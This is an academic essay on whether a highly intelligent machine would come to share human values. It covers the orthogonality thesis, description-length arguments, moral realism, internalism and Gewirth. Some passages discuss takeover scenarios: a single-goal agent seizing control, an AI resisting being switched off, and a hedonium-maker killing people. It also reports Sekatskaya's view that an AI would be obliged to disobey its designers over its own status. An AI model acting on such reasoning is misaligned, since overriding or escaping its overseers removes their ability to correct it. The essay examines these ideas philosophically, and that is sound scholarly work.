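*Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, suggests that kindness began as a by-product of how our ancestors predicted one another, rather than as something any thoughtful being would arrive at. Our ancestors needed these predictions to tell friends from enemies. Brains are hard to predict, but because human brains are much alike, each ancestor could use their own as a model by imagining being in the other's place. Evolution never fully separated this imagining from the imaginer's own feelings, so people wince when they see somebody drop a rock on their toe. Yudkowsky and Soares think that friendship, romantic love and family love later blurred together into a general goodwill.

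A machine cannot take this shortcut, because it does not start with a brain like ours. It has to learn about people from the outside, as it would learn about the weather, and it can become good at predicting pain without having any reaction like a wince. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. Evolution might have given these aliens instincts tied to exact degrees of kinship, such as 50% for one relative and 12.5% for another, and they might never have felt warmth towards strangers.

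Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the story about empathy is a guess, and they expect the real history to be more complicated. The evidence about individual upbringing is firmer. *AGI imagined* reviews long-term studies of children by Kochanska and colleagues, who found that conscience develops through temperament, parenting and socialisation together. Gentle parenting did more for a child's conscience when the child was securely attached to the parent. *AGI imagined* uses these findings to raise the question of whether early socialisation might produce a moral AI. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it, because upbringing affects us through the details of our brains. In any case, a machine that people had raised like a child would not have reached its values without human input.

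Yudkowsky and Soares extend the point to culture. In their reading of history, the belief that God made all human beings and gave them equal status helped to end most slavery, and they doubt that every path humanity could have taken would have led to the same universal concern. This is a lot to infer from one history that nobody can rerun. The Chinese philosopher Mozi taught impartial concern for everyone in the fifth century BC, so the idea, at least, does not depend on Christianity.

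Some of our values may depend on being human, and others only on being an evolved animal that lives in groups. Bostrom would not be surprised if intelligent aliens wanted food and avoided injury, and he thinks a social species might show loyalty to its group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation. Yudkowsky and Soares think love and friendship might arise in quite a few evolved species, though they are less hopeful about machines. The premise is therefore strongest for a solitary agent that faces none of the pressures that shaped us. If some of our values are good responses to common pressures, a machine under the same pressures might acquire them without our history.

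### Complexity and fragility

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the argument as a whole but accepts that human values are complex, using shopping as an example. A buyer may care about a product's price, safety, beauty, reliability and sustainability, how much effort it takes to get, and whether the seller deserves support. Even with a list of only 24 criteria, it would be unclear how to measure elegance, how much safety to give up for it, or whether to simply add the scores together. Heylighen also thinks most of our values are implicit, so we could not write them all down.

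Sotala points out in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* that most other concepts are complicated too. A short English sentence cannot fully define them, just as it cannot fully define happiness, yet learning programs learn many of them. So the complexity of values does not by itself show that they would be unusually hard for a machine to learn.

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that human value is fragile. One of his examples is a mind that has almost all our values but lacks boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. Another is a mind that knows which feelings people most enjoy but not that those feelings should be about something real, so it feels as though it has made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either.

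An example shows how the first of these goes wrong. Suppose three hour-long pieces of music give a listener 10, 9 and 8 units of enjoyment, and each repeat of a piece gives half as much as the previous hearing. With three hours to fill, the listener does best to hear each piece once, for a total of 27. An agent that has copied everything except the halving plays the first piece three times. It counts this as 30, but the listener gets 10 + 5 + 2.5 = 17.5. If the agent keeps playing the piece forever, its count rises without limit, while the listener's total stays below 20.

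The result depends on how long the agent continues and how completely it controls what happens. Over three hours, the listener loses about a third of the possible enjoyment, which is regrettable but not catastrophic. The agent is also not alien, because we can say exactly what it is doing and why, and it would agree with us about which piece was best. Fragility is therefore a good reason to worry about a powerful agent with almost human values, but it is weak evidence that a machine's values would be unrecognisable.

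### The argument from description length

Complexity can also lead to this conclusion through probability. The Kolmogorov complexity of a goal g, written K(g), is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A standard way to favour simple goals is to give each goal a prior probability (its probability before any evidence) proportional to 2^−K(g). That value is roughly the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. For a particular 10-bit program, the chance is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

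For two goals g and h, only the difference in length matters:

P(g) / P(h) = 2^−K(g) / 2^−K(h) = 2^(K(h) − K(g))

Suppose it takes 100 bits to specify the goal of computing digits of pi and 1,100 bits to specify human values. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, the first goal is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) times as likely as the second. Nobody knows how long a specification of human values would be, but 1,000 bits is only 125 characters of plain text at 8 bits each, so the real difference seems likely to be larger.

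The number is less reliable than it looks, because K depends on the programming language. Changing languages can shift K by up to the length of a program that translates one into the other. Such a translator may well be longer than 1,000 bits, so a gap of that size in one language could vanish in another. There is also no clear reason to treat coin tosses as a model of how agents get their goals, since training doesn't work that way.

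The calculation also assumes that only one exact set of values would be recognisable, although people's values differ and we can still recognise one another's. Suppose 400 of the extra 1,000 bits could take any value without making the result unrecognisable. There would then be 2⁴⁰⁰ acceptable goals, and the digits of pi would still be 2⁶⁰⁰ times as likely as all of them together, so a recognisable result would remain hopelessly unlikely. But if 990 of the bits were free, the ratio would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds therefore depend on how many bits have to be right, which nobody has measured. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive*, an essay about the thesis, raises much the same question by wondering whether human values are "a tiny golden thread" or something large and fuzzy.

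A more important reply applies to agents that have observed people. Such an agent needs a model of the world to plan, and a good model of a world with humans in it will include what humans care about, because that helps to predict what they do. Sotala says he found the argument from the complexity of value much less convincing after learning that a program trained on a task as simple as judging whether English sentences are valid also develops an internal representation of many regularities of the world. If the agent already represents human values in detail, its goal need only refer to that representation.

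The relevant length is then K(h | w), the number of bits needed to specify the goal h for an agent that already has the world model w. Suppose picking out human values within the model takes 120 bits, while the digits of pi still take 100. The ratio falls from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2²⁰. Human values are still about a million times less likely, but 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can supply 20 bits, so a fairly small amount of guidance from people might make up the difference.

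This reply makes concept-sharing more likely, but it leaves value-sharing as one possibility among a great many. A world model supplies the concept of what people value, but it gives the agent no motive to promote those things. The model also makes it easy to refer to millions of other things, such as rainfall or the price of copper, and, with one further instruction, to specify the goal of frustrating human values. Dung makes the same point about moral reasoning: an agent could answer moral questions better than anyone and have no wish to act on its answers.

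A short reference might also pick out the wrong thing. A good model contains what people value, what they say they value and what they reward, and these are probably about equally easy to refer to. Sotala recalls someone with strong psychopathic traits who believed, until a rather late age, that people cried as a deliberate trick to get sympathy. This person was charming and socially successful, and learned otherwise only when a romantic partner was crying in their arms. The anecdote shows that someone can succeed socially with a mistaken model of other people, though one case proves little.

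An agent that had never observed people would not have the shortcut. If an agent did have the shortcut and people supplied the missing 20 bits of guidance, its values would no longer be free of human input.

### The frame problem

Heylighen argues that intelligence cannot be separated from values because of the frame problem, which he describes as the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter in a realistic world. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, has 30⁶⁰ sequences, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms, which is also more than any computer could evaluate.

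Living things cope because their values direct their attention to what matters. An animal's senses pick out danger without first building a neutral picture of its surroundings. Heylighen argues that an agent with a single rigid goal would lack such a filter. A machine trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider threats such as termites, sunspots and nesting birds. If it replaced wood with metal to stop the termites, it would have to deal with rust. He concludes that no agent, however intelligent, could remove every obstacle, and that a machine pursuing only one goal is extremely unlikely to gain the power to exterminate humanity.

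Deep Blue is a fairly good counterexample to the general claim. It faced the same 10⁸⁸ sequences and beat Kasparov after examining a tiny fraction of them, because it had rules for judging unfinished positions. Those rules did the filtering that Heylighen says an intelligent system needs, but they measured a player's prospects in chess. An agent needs a standard of relevance that suits its own goal, but that goal need not be a human one. The agent also doesn't have to find the best possible plan, only one that is better than its rivals' plans.

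Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, and he accepts that more computing power helps a great deal with such problems. The dispute is about open-ended situations, where a few rules about king safety would help little. Dung leaves a similar question open. But Heylighen's account of evolution suggests how an agent might acquire a rich filter without human help. Over billions of years, natural selection for fitness alone produced an enormous variety of tastes, fears and attachments, which work as rough stand-ins for fitness. Selection or learning directed at some other criterion might produce an equally rich set of stand-ins, adapted to different circumstances.

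If the objection works, it does show that a capable agent would need many intermediate standards in addition to a formula and a search procedure. Some of these standards might come to guide the agent more than the formula did. They could include things we recognise, such as caution about damage or an eye for useful tools.

Heylighen thinks language models avoid the frame problem by learning what people find relevant from human writing, and that they absorb human ethics along with it. This may be right, but it does not apply to an agent with no human writing to learn from. His view of such agents is closer to his opponents' than it appears. He holds that AI has no inherent values because it does not have to keep itself alive, and he warns that AI agents selected for their ability to grow and copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with ours.

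### Selection pressure

The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip-maker could exist but argues that training, competition and self-improvement are unlikely to produce one, because keeping its goal would be a burden. As the agent's understanding of physics changed, it would have to keep translating its deepest theories back into the everyday idea of a piece of bent wire. It would have to go on caring about paperclips after discovering that it did so because of an accident of training, and refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptable. It would also face rivals that pursued intelligence and power directly, without these burdens.

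On this view, the winners would value intelligence itself. The essay offers human history as weak evidence. Intelligence turned our ancestors' narrow urge to explore the next valley into a much more general drive, which now includes a wish to map the radiation left over from the early universe. According to the essay, though, the winners might be quite indifferent to whether people survive.

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept much of this, since the thesis is not about which agents would win a competition. A harder problem for the essay, which it acknowledges, is that an agent with a narrow goal may have to win only once. If it gained control of everything before any rival appeared, nobody would be left to exploit its inefficiency. The essay replies that keeping control permanently is difficult and would keep requiring more intelligence. That seems true, but the agent could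 meet this requirement by treating intelligence as a means to its goal. The essay responds that what matters in the long run is whether an agent's motives hold up as its understanding changes, and predicts that a narrow goal would hold up less well.

Selection also may not favour intelligence. A commenter on the essay points out that ants are very successful, and that small agents that copy themselves quickly and with few resources might outcompete cleverer ones. The problem of translation applies to intelligence too, because an agent that valued it would have to decide what counted as intelligence each time its theories changed.

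Mathematical goals survive changes in our understanding of physics better than a goal like making paperclips. The digits of pi stay the same whatever physics turns out to be, so an agent devoted to them would have little need to reinterpret its goal. It could still lose to a rival that spent its resources on growth instead of digits. Information gain and empowerment partly avoid this problem because they reward a better model of the world and a wider range of options, which is roughly what selection favours according to the essay. If the essay is right, the most successful agents might have values fairly close to those two formulas. We would probably recognise something like curiosity in them, but have no reason to expect compassion.

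### Interpreting an alien agent

The argument so far depends on the assumption that an agent could have values quite unlike ours and still count as having values. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to doubt this. Suppose an interpreter wants to find out what a stranger believes and wants, but they share no language. The interpreter can observe only the stranger's behaviour, and beliefs and desires explain behaviour only in combination. A man who walks away from a well may think the water is poisoned, or he may not be thirsty.

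Davidson's solution was to assume that the stranger is mostly right about the world and mostly wants things that make sense to us. In "Mental Events" (1970), he wrote that we look for a theory on which the other person is consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by our own lights. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. On his view, if no reading of this kind fits, we have no reason to think the creature has beliefs or desires at all. It would follow that nobody could ever discover an agent with wholly alien values, because we could recognise something as an agent only if we found it largely like us.

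Davidson's argument may exclude an agent that is alien in every respect, but it seems to leave room for one that shares our beliefs about the world and none of our final goals. We can understand the pebble sorters because we can credit them with true beliefs about stones and numbers and with sensible ways of building the heaps they want. Only their final goal is odd. Similarly, an agent that computed digits of pi would know a great deal about silicon and electricity, and we could follow its reasons for wanting more of both.

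A mathematical result makes it even harder to draw conclusions from successful interpretation. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Armstrong and Sören Mindermann treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a planner, which turns those scores into actions. They show that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner.

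Suppose a robot can either free a trapped cat or pick up a coin, and it always frees the cat. At least three accounts fit:

| Planner | Score for freeing the cat | Score for taking the coin | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the highest score | 1 | 0 | Frees the cat |
| Chooses the lowest score | 0 | 1 | Frees the cat |
| Ignores the scores and always goes to the cat | Any | Any | Frees the cat |

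The robot in the first row values the cat and acts sensibly. The robot in the second row values the coin, but its design is so bad that it always does the opposite of what it wants. An observer could never tell them apart by watching them, but the difference could matter a good deal, because if an engineer corrected the second robot's planner, it would leave the cat and take the coin.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account does not work either. Reversing both the planner and the scores adds almost nothing to the length of a description, and some absurd accounts are about as simple as any account can be. They argue that the description we would consider correct for a human being, with real preferences and real mistakes, is probably longer than these absurd ones. We therefore need something besides behaviour and simplicity to identify the correct account.

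Davidson would agree that interpretation needs such an assumption, which charity provides. But if we choose the first row because of charity, our finding that the robot loves cats comes partly from us. Training has the same problem, because it also selects agents by what they do. Redwood Research notes that some people expect a trained AI to want reward itself, while others expect it to have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. It notes that the same argument supports both guesses, because either motive would produce behaviour that training favours.

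Davidson might reply that there is no fact about what an agent wants beyond the best interpretation of everything it does. That view is more plausible for people than for the robot, because an engineer can open the robot's program and see whether it picks the highest score or the lowest. But a program that has learned its behaviour may have no separate planner or list of scores, in which case an engineer would first have to work out which parts, if any, do those jobs.

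## Whether reasoning alone could lead a machine to moral values

Hume held that reason can only serve wants that come from somewhere else, but many philosophers have held otherwise. Socrates argued that nobody does wrong knowingly, and Immanuel Kant thought that moral agency rests on rationality itself. If either was right, a machine might reason its way to moral values much as it might to a theorem. Its values could then include fairness or compassion despite their formal origin.

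The usual argument for this starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Written out, it runs:

1. Some moral claims are true in the way that theorems are true.
2. A good enough reasoner would discover them.
3. An agent that discovers what it ought to do is moved to do it.
4. The values of a good enough reasoner would therefore approach the moral truth, and so approach ours, or at least what ours ought to be.

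In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the first three claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". All three have to hold, and philosophers dispute each one.

### Moral truths and theorems

In *Against Coercion* (November 2026), the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya points out that a correct proof of a theorem gives the same result whether a human, an AI or an extraterrestrial produces it. She thinks that if moral truths are real in the same sense, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about them. She does not claim certainty, because what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them would still be open questions.

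In 1973, Paul Benacerraf asked how people can discover mathematical truths. Tables and trees affect our senses, which helps to explain why our beliefs about them are mostly right. Numbers don't affect anything, so it is hard to say why our beliefs about them should match the facts. Moral truths, if there are any, don't seem to affect anything either. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane argues in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024) that our mathematical beliefs are no more self-evident, provable or supported by experience than our moral ones. If he is right, anyone who rejects moral knowledge because nobody can observe goodness should reject mathematical knowledge too.

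So far the comparison helps the realist. But a proof shows only that a theorem follows from certain axioms, and other axioms may give other theorems. In Euclid's geometry, if a point is not on a line, exactly one line through that point never meets the first line, and the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. In hyperbolic geometry, there are many such lines, and the angles always add up to less than 180 degrees. A human and a machine would agree about what follows from each set of axioms. They would need to choose between the two geometries only if they wanted to know which one fits physical space.

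In *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane considers extending this attitude to most of mathematics. On this view, called pluralism, roughly every consistent set of axioms describes some part of mathematical reality. For example, mathematicians disagree about the Axiom of Choice, which, given the other standard axioms, is equivalent to the claim that every vector space has a basis. A pluralist says the axiom is true of some kinds of set and false of others. Pluralism would solve Benacerraf's puzzle, because mathematicians would almost certainly arrive at truths whichever consistent axioms they adopted.

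In his *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024), Clarke-Doane makes an exception for arithmetic, which he treats as having a single set of truths. Sekatskaya's comparison therefore works best if morality resembles arithmetic. If it resembles geometry, humans and machines could reason perfectly and still follow different moralities.

### When moral axioms conflict

Suppose an agent can save five people only by killing one. One moral system has the axiom that an agent must save as many lives as possible, and another has the axiom that an agent must never kill an innocent person. Clarke-Doane uses subscripts to distinguish the resulting kinds of obligation. The agent ought₁ to kill the one and ought₂ not to. If pluralism holds for morality, both statements are true.

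An inquiry in geometry could end there, but an agent facing a moral question still has to act, and it cannot both kill and not kill. Clarke-Doane concludes that practical questions need a single answer in a way that mathematical ones do not, and that no collection of moral facts provides it.

A realist might reply that one kind of "ought" has a special authority and the others only imitate it. Clarke-Doane answers that the rival "ought" will have a corresponding property, which we could call authority*. The agent would then have to decide whether to follow authority or authority*. This answer will not satisfy someone who thinks genuine authority settles the matter by definition, but it is hard to say what besides a definition would persuade an agent that had so far followed authority* to switch.

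The realist could reject pluralism about morality and insist that only one set of moral axioms is correct. But the realist then cannot use the pluralist's solution to Benacerraf's puzzle, because a reasoner who began with the wrong axioms would miss the truth. Greater intelligence would let a machine derive more consequences from its moral axioms and find any contradictions between them. It is much less clear that greater intelligence would lead a machine with consistent but wrong axioms to the right ones.

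In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Clarke-Doane says that even if we knew the moral facts, the practical question of what to do would remain. He is responding to Timothy Williamson, who holds that we know many moral truths that do not depend on our minds. The abstract of *The Normative Pluriverse* criticises how Clarke-Doane presents his challenge but offers an improved version, which it treats as a challenge to an important form of realism.

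### Whether moral knowledge motivates

Even if a machine found the moral truth, it might not be motivated to act on it. Internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. Externalists think that a person can make such a judgement and have no motivation to act on it, and that any motivation comes from a separate desire, such as the desire to be a good person. Suppose a man says he is convinced that eating meat is wrong, then orders a steak without any reluctance. An externalist can believe him, but an internalist has to doubt that he is really convinced.

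The argument for moral machines needs both realism and internalism. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in this area of philosophy accepted or leaned towards realism, while about 41% favoured internalism and 45% externalism. If opinions on the two questions were independent, about 27% would favour both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the actual share is probably lower. The combination is evidently a minority view, though a survey cannot show whether it is right.

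Many internalists hold a weaker version of the view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Even when a moral judgement does motivate, other desires can outweigh it, as when somebody knowingly breaks a promise for money.

In his main objection, Dung grants internalism in its strongest form. He describes amoralists, who understand moral theory very well but are completely unmoved by it. One could be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice. Strong internalists allow that such people could exist, but say that the professor makes no genuine moral judgement when she calls an act wrong. They could say the same of a superintelligent machine that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Accepting internalism would therefore change how we describe such a machine without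 making it any less likely to exist.

This creates a problem for the original argument, because "discover" can mean two things. If discovering a moral truth requires only answering moral questions correctly, a good reasoner may well do it, but the discovery may not motivate the reasoner. If discovery requires a judgement that motivates, the third claim is true by definition, but intelligence may not be enough to make the discovery.

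Sekatskaya's account of freedom leaves a similar gap. She distinguishes recognising an obligation from being compelled to fulfil it, and says that a free agent must be able to do wrong. Yet she also says that an AI that is a genuine moral agent will follow the objective moral truth. A free AI might choose not to, unless "genuine moral agent" already means one that chooses well.

### Street's ideally coherent Caligula

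In a 2009 essay, the philosopher Sharon Street discusses an "ideally coherent Caligula", an example she borrows from Allan Gibbard. This version of the notoriously cruel Roman emperor wants above all to torture other people for fun. He knows all the relevant facts, makes no errors of logic and has no other values that conflict with his cruelty.

Someone arguing with a real tyrant could appeal to his love for his sister, his wish to be admired or his fear of assassination. The coherent Caligula has already taken all such considerations into account. Street thinks people's reasons depend on what follows from their own values, so she accepts that he has reason to torture, though the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him.

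A realist would say that Caligula has missed the fact that other people's suffering matters. But Caligula could make every valid inference and still not see this, unless he accepted a premise about suffering that he has no reason of his own to accept. To reach moral values by reasoning, he would need some ability to see what is worth wanting, as well as consistency and knowledge of non-moral facts. Realists and their opponents disagree about whether this ability exists, and whether it comes with other kinds of intelligence.

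Few if any real people are as coherent as Street's Caligula, because human values often conflict and nearly always include something a critic can appeal to. A machine whose utility function has a single term would come much closer. The agent that computes digits of pi is not cruel, but a moral critic would have just as little to appeal to in its values.

### Gewirth's derivation of morality from agency

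Alan Gewirth tried to show that even an agent like Caligula contradicts himself. His argument, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), does not start from any moral truth. It starts from the fact that an agent acts for purposes, and each line is something the agent has to accept about itself:

1. I act freely to achieve some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, or at least as good enough to act for.
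3. I cannot achieve this or any other purpose without freedom and well-being. (By well-being, Gewirth means the conditions that successful action requires, such as life and health.)
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means holding that other agents ought not to take them away.
6. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
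7. Every other agent with purposes has the same ground, so I must grant the same right to them.

Gewirth's argument concludes with the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires agents to respect their own freedom and well-being and that of those their actions affect. If the derivation works, it should apply to any machine that has purposes, however strange. The digit-computing agent needs memory, electricity and freedom from interference, so it would have to claim a right to these and then grant people equivalent rights. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett cite Mark Waser's 2008 suggestion that, because of this principle, AI systems would converge on certain moral systems under only mild constraints.

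The decisive step is from "I must claim freedom" in line 5 to "I must grant it to others" in line 7. Critics generally accept that someone who claims a right merely for being an agent must extend it to every agent, but they deny that the agent had to claim a right at all. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something is quite different from having a right to it. He thought that rights depend on social rules, and compared claiming one without such rules to presenting a cheque in a society that has no money.

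The difficulty is easier to see if line 5 is read in two ways.

| What I claim for myself | What consistency makes me accept about you |
|---|---|
| I need you not to interfere with me | You need me not to interfere with you |
| You have a duty not to interfere with me | I have a duty not to interfere with you |

The first four lines support the claim in the top row, but an agent can accept what follows from that claim and remain entirely selfish. A chess player knows that her opponent needs to protect his king, and attacks it anyway. Gewirth's conclusion would follow from the bottom row, but a selfish agent doesn't need to speak of duties, because it can want others to keep out of its way and try to make them do so.

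Deryck Beyleveld, who defended the argument at length in 1991, thinks that because an agent must oppose any interference with the things it needs, it must also believe that others ought not to interfere. But Caligula can oppose a rebellion without believing that the rebels have any reason to give up. Most philosophers have remained unconvinced for something like this reason.

Sekatskaya proposes a more modest version of the same step. An AI that valued its own autonomy and creativity could recognise that these also have value for other agents, and could respect theirs while expecting the same in return. This is easier to believe than Gewirth's argument because it claims only that the AI might do this, whereas Gewirth needed to show that the AI would contradict itself if it didn't.

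### Reasoning about one's own goals

A machine might change its goals just by thinking about them. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a given goal, from general intelligence, which can also reflect on the goal. They argue that the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, but that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control.

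A chess program that knows nothing beyond the 64 squares is not dangerous. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the game and recognise that someone could switch it off or that it could bribe an opponent. Müller and Cannon point out that people also look beyond a game to see what matters. For example, an adult playing a young child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

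Müller and Cannon then imagine a much improved AlphaGo. Those who fear such a machine suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon ask why its thinking should stop there, and write that the line "seems to be arbitrary".

Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis does not depend on such a line. The machine could reason about whether winning at Go was a worthwhile goal, but like the cube-maker it would judge any change by the goal it already had, and so would normally keep that goal.

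Häggström adds that intelligence also involves rejecting false thoughts, so a cleverer agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means "fewer wins at Go", the machine will correctly reject the claim that killing all humans has negative utility when the killing doesn't change the number of wins. A moral realist would object that the killing is also bad regardless of the machine's goal, and Häggström agrees that his reply fails if the whole Tall Order is true.

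The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-maker could not realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal such as simply making paperclips. One might build a machine open to moral argument by giving it the more open-ended goal, but it would need a measure of which goals are worthier. If people supplied that measure, the machine's values would not come from reasoning alone.

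Häggström describes a case where an ordinary paperclip-maker would change its goal. A more powerful AI devoted to ecosystems threatens to destroy the paperclip-maker and every paperclip in reach, but promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip-maker adopts its goal. The paperclip-maker agrees because that leads to more paperclips. The other AI's reasons for caring about ecosystems don't influence the decision.

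Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. They add that this often happens when two goals conflict. A parent who works late may begin to question her ambition because she also wants to see her children. A machine with one goal would have no such conflict, but one whose training had left it with many partly formed goals might. It could therefore be more open to moral argument, although its conclusions would depend on which goals it had.

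A good agent's tendency to protect its goals can also keep it good. Sekatskaya imagines a pill that would stop us caring about babies and perhaps make us enjoy killing them. People with a moral sense would refuse it even for a reward, because they care about babies now. An AI that shared our values would have the same reason not to delete those values, but this does not explain how it could acquire them by reasoning.

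### Whether moral learning depends on other learning

The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested a less direct connection between intelligence and morality. In the 2020 passage that Dung quotes, he proposes that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to ethically relevant features may depend on each other. If so, it would be hard to remove moral responsiveness from a very intelligent machine without damaging its general intelligence. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits. He claims only that moral responsiveness might be a deep feature of machines with high general intelligence, not that every superintelligence must be moral.

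Dung answers Railton as he answered Müller and Cannon, by saying that moral understanding does not entail moral motivation. This is a good answer if "responding" to someone's pain means recognising it and knowing that it matters morally. If responding also includes being moved by the pain, Dung's distinction does not refute Railton, and the dispute becomes an empirical one about whether an agent could learn to understand other minds very well without coming to care about them. Dung says as much when he explains that the orthogonality thesis would be undermined by evidence that an agent can acquire certain abilities only if it has certain goals.

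The evidence from psychopathy does not settle whether reasoning alone could lead a machine to moral values. Psychopaths' cognitive deficits and their lack of concern may have a common cause in the human brain, and a machine need not share it.

Dung also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This might suggest that the intelligence behind good physics also helps people see moral truths. But many of the physicists who left Germany were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, so they had reason to oppose Hitler without any unusual moral insight. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, were enthusiastic Nazis.

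Myers and Everett report growing evidence that, among AI systems already in use, more capable models agree more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and note that a capable model without such training does not show the same agreement. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about the effect of intelligence alone.

Myers and Everett also ran nine studies with 3,895 participants and found that people infer both moral competence and moral motivation from a machine's intelligence. In two pilot studies, participants who read that a breakthrough had made an AI more intelligent rated it as both more moral and more dangerous. People evidently find it natural to think that a highly intelligent machine would reject a goal like making paperclips, perhaps because their experience is with other people, who usually have some moral motivation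 already.

### From truth to other values

An agent might start by valuing truth in general, rather than moral truth in particular, and acquire other values from there. An agent that wanted true beliefs would have reason to avoid deceiving itself and to welcome criticism. It would learn more from honest informants than from liars, so it might come to value honesty. It would also benefit from other inquirers who were alive, educated and free to disagree with it. Elon Musk argued along these lines when he launched xAI in 2023, saying that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because people make the universe more interesting.

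Most of these values would be instrumental. The information-seeking agent would care about honest colleagues only as long as they told it things it could not find out more easily by itself. It might prefer frightened informants to free ones if they gave more accurate answers. Its interest in people would not protect them from harm, since it might cause a famine to see what happened.

A love of truth would help with one part of the realist argument, because an agent that wanted to know everything would have a reason to find out whether cruelty is wrong. Computing digits of pi gives an agent little reason to ask. If moral truths exist and knowing them motivates an agent to act on them, curiosity might therefore be enough to make such an agent moral. If knowing them does not motivate it, the agent would learn them as it learns any other fact, without changing how it acts.

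### Whether we would recognise the true morality

If all three premises of the realist argument are true, a machine's values would approach the moral truth, but that truth might be far from what people believe. Around 1785, when sex between men was punishable by death in England, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that it should not be a crime, but he never published it. If Bentham was right, a machine that had converged on the moral truth at that time would have opposed a law that prevailing opinion supported, and its values would have shocked nearly everyone.

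Sekatskaya accepts that the list of values an AI's designers give it could contradict the true one. If the AI discovered such a contradiction, she says, it would have a moral obligation to disobey its designers. She expects one such conflict to be over the AI's own status, if people treated it as a mere tool when it was in fact a moral agent.

Bentham's conclusion shocked people, but they could have followed his reasons, because he appealed to harm and pleasure, which they already cared about. Häggström takes a harder case from Bostrom, in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter and that we should maximise the balance of pleasure over suffering. A superintelligent machine that discovered this would have reason to turn all available matter into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second.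 Human brains are presumably far from the best arrangement, so the machine would kill us and use the material. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and the machine converts the other hundred billion or so galaxies.

The hedonium-maker would be surprisingly recognisable. We could say exactly what it favoured, it would share our concept of pleasure, and it would value pleasure for its own sake, as most people do. But most of us would probably think it had made a mistake, because it would value friendship, achievement and survival only as sources of pleasure.

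We might be wrong about that, and it is hard to see how we could find out. A computer can check a mathematical proof that is too long for anyone to read, because mathematicians agree on the axioms and the rules of inference. Nobody could build a similar checker for morality without first settling which moral axioms were correct. If a machine reached a moral conclusion that horrified us, we would have no independent way to tell whether the conclusion was true, resulted from an error or followed from different axioms.

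Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, pictures an agent's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could end almost anywhere, and if the Tall Order is right, only at the true morality. An intermediate possibility is a limited number of stable endpoints, each of which attracts the agents that start near it. An agent that began with roughly human values might then reason its way to an improved version of them, while one that began by valuing compression or the digits of pi could reason just as well and end up somewhere else.

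## Whether value concepts can be learned without feelings or a body

An agent that could not reason its way to human values might still learn from examples what we mean by words like "cruel" and "kind". Some philosophers doubt this because they think cruel acts may have nothing in common that an outsider could detect. Another doubt, from biology, is that even if a machine used the words well, perhaps nothing could be good or bad for it, because it does not have to keep itself alive.

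### The shapelessness thesis

The philosophical doubt goes back to John McDowell's "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, explains that McDowell was arguing against R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie. McDowell took both to think that calling an act cruel combines noticing a neutral feature of it with taking an attitude to it, so someone without the attitude could still learn to use the word.

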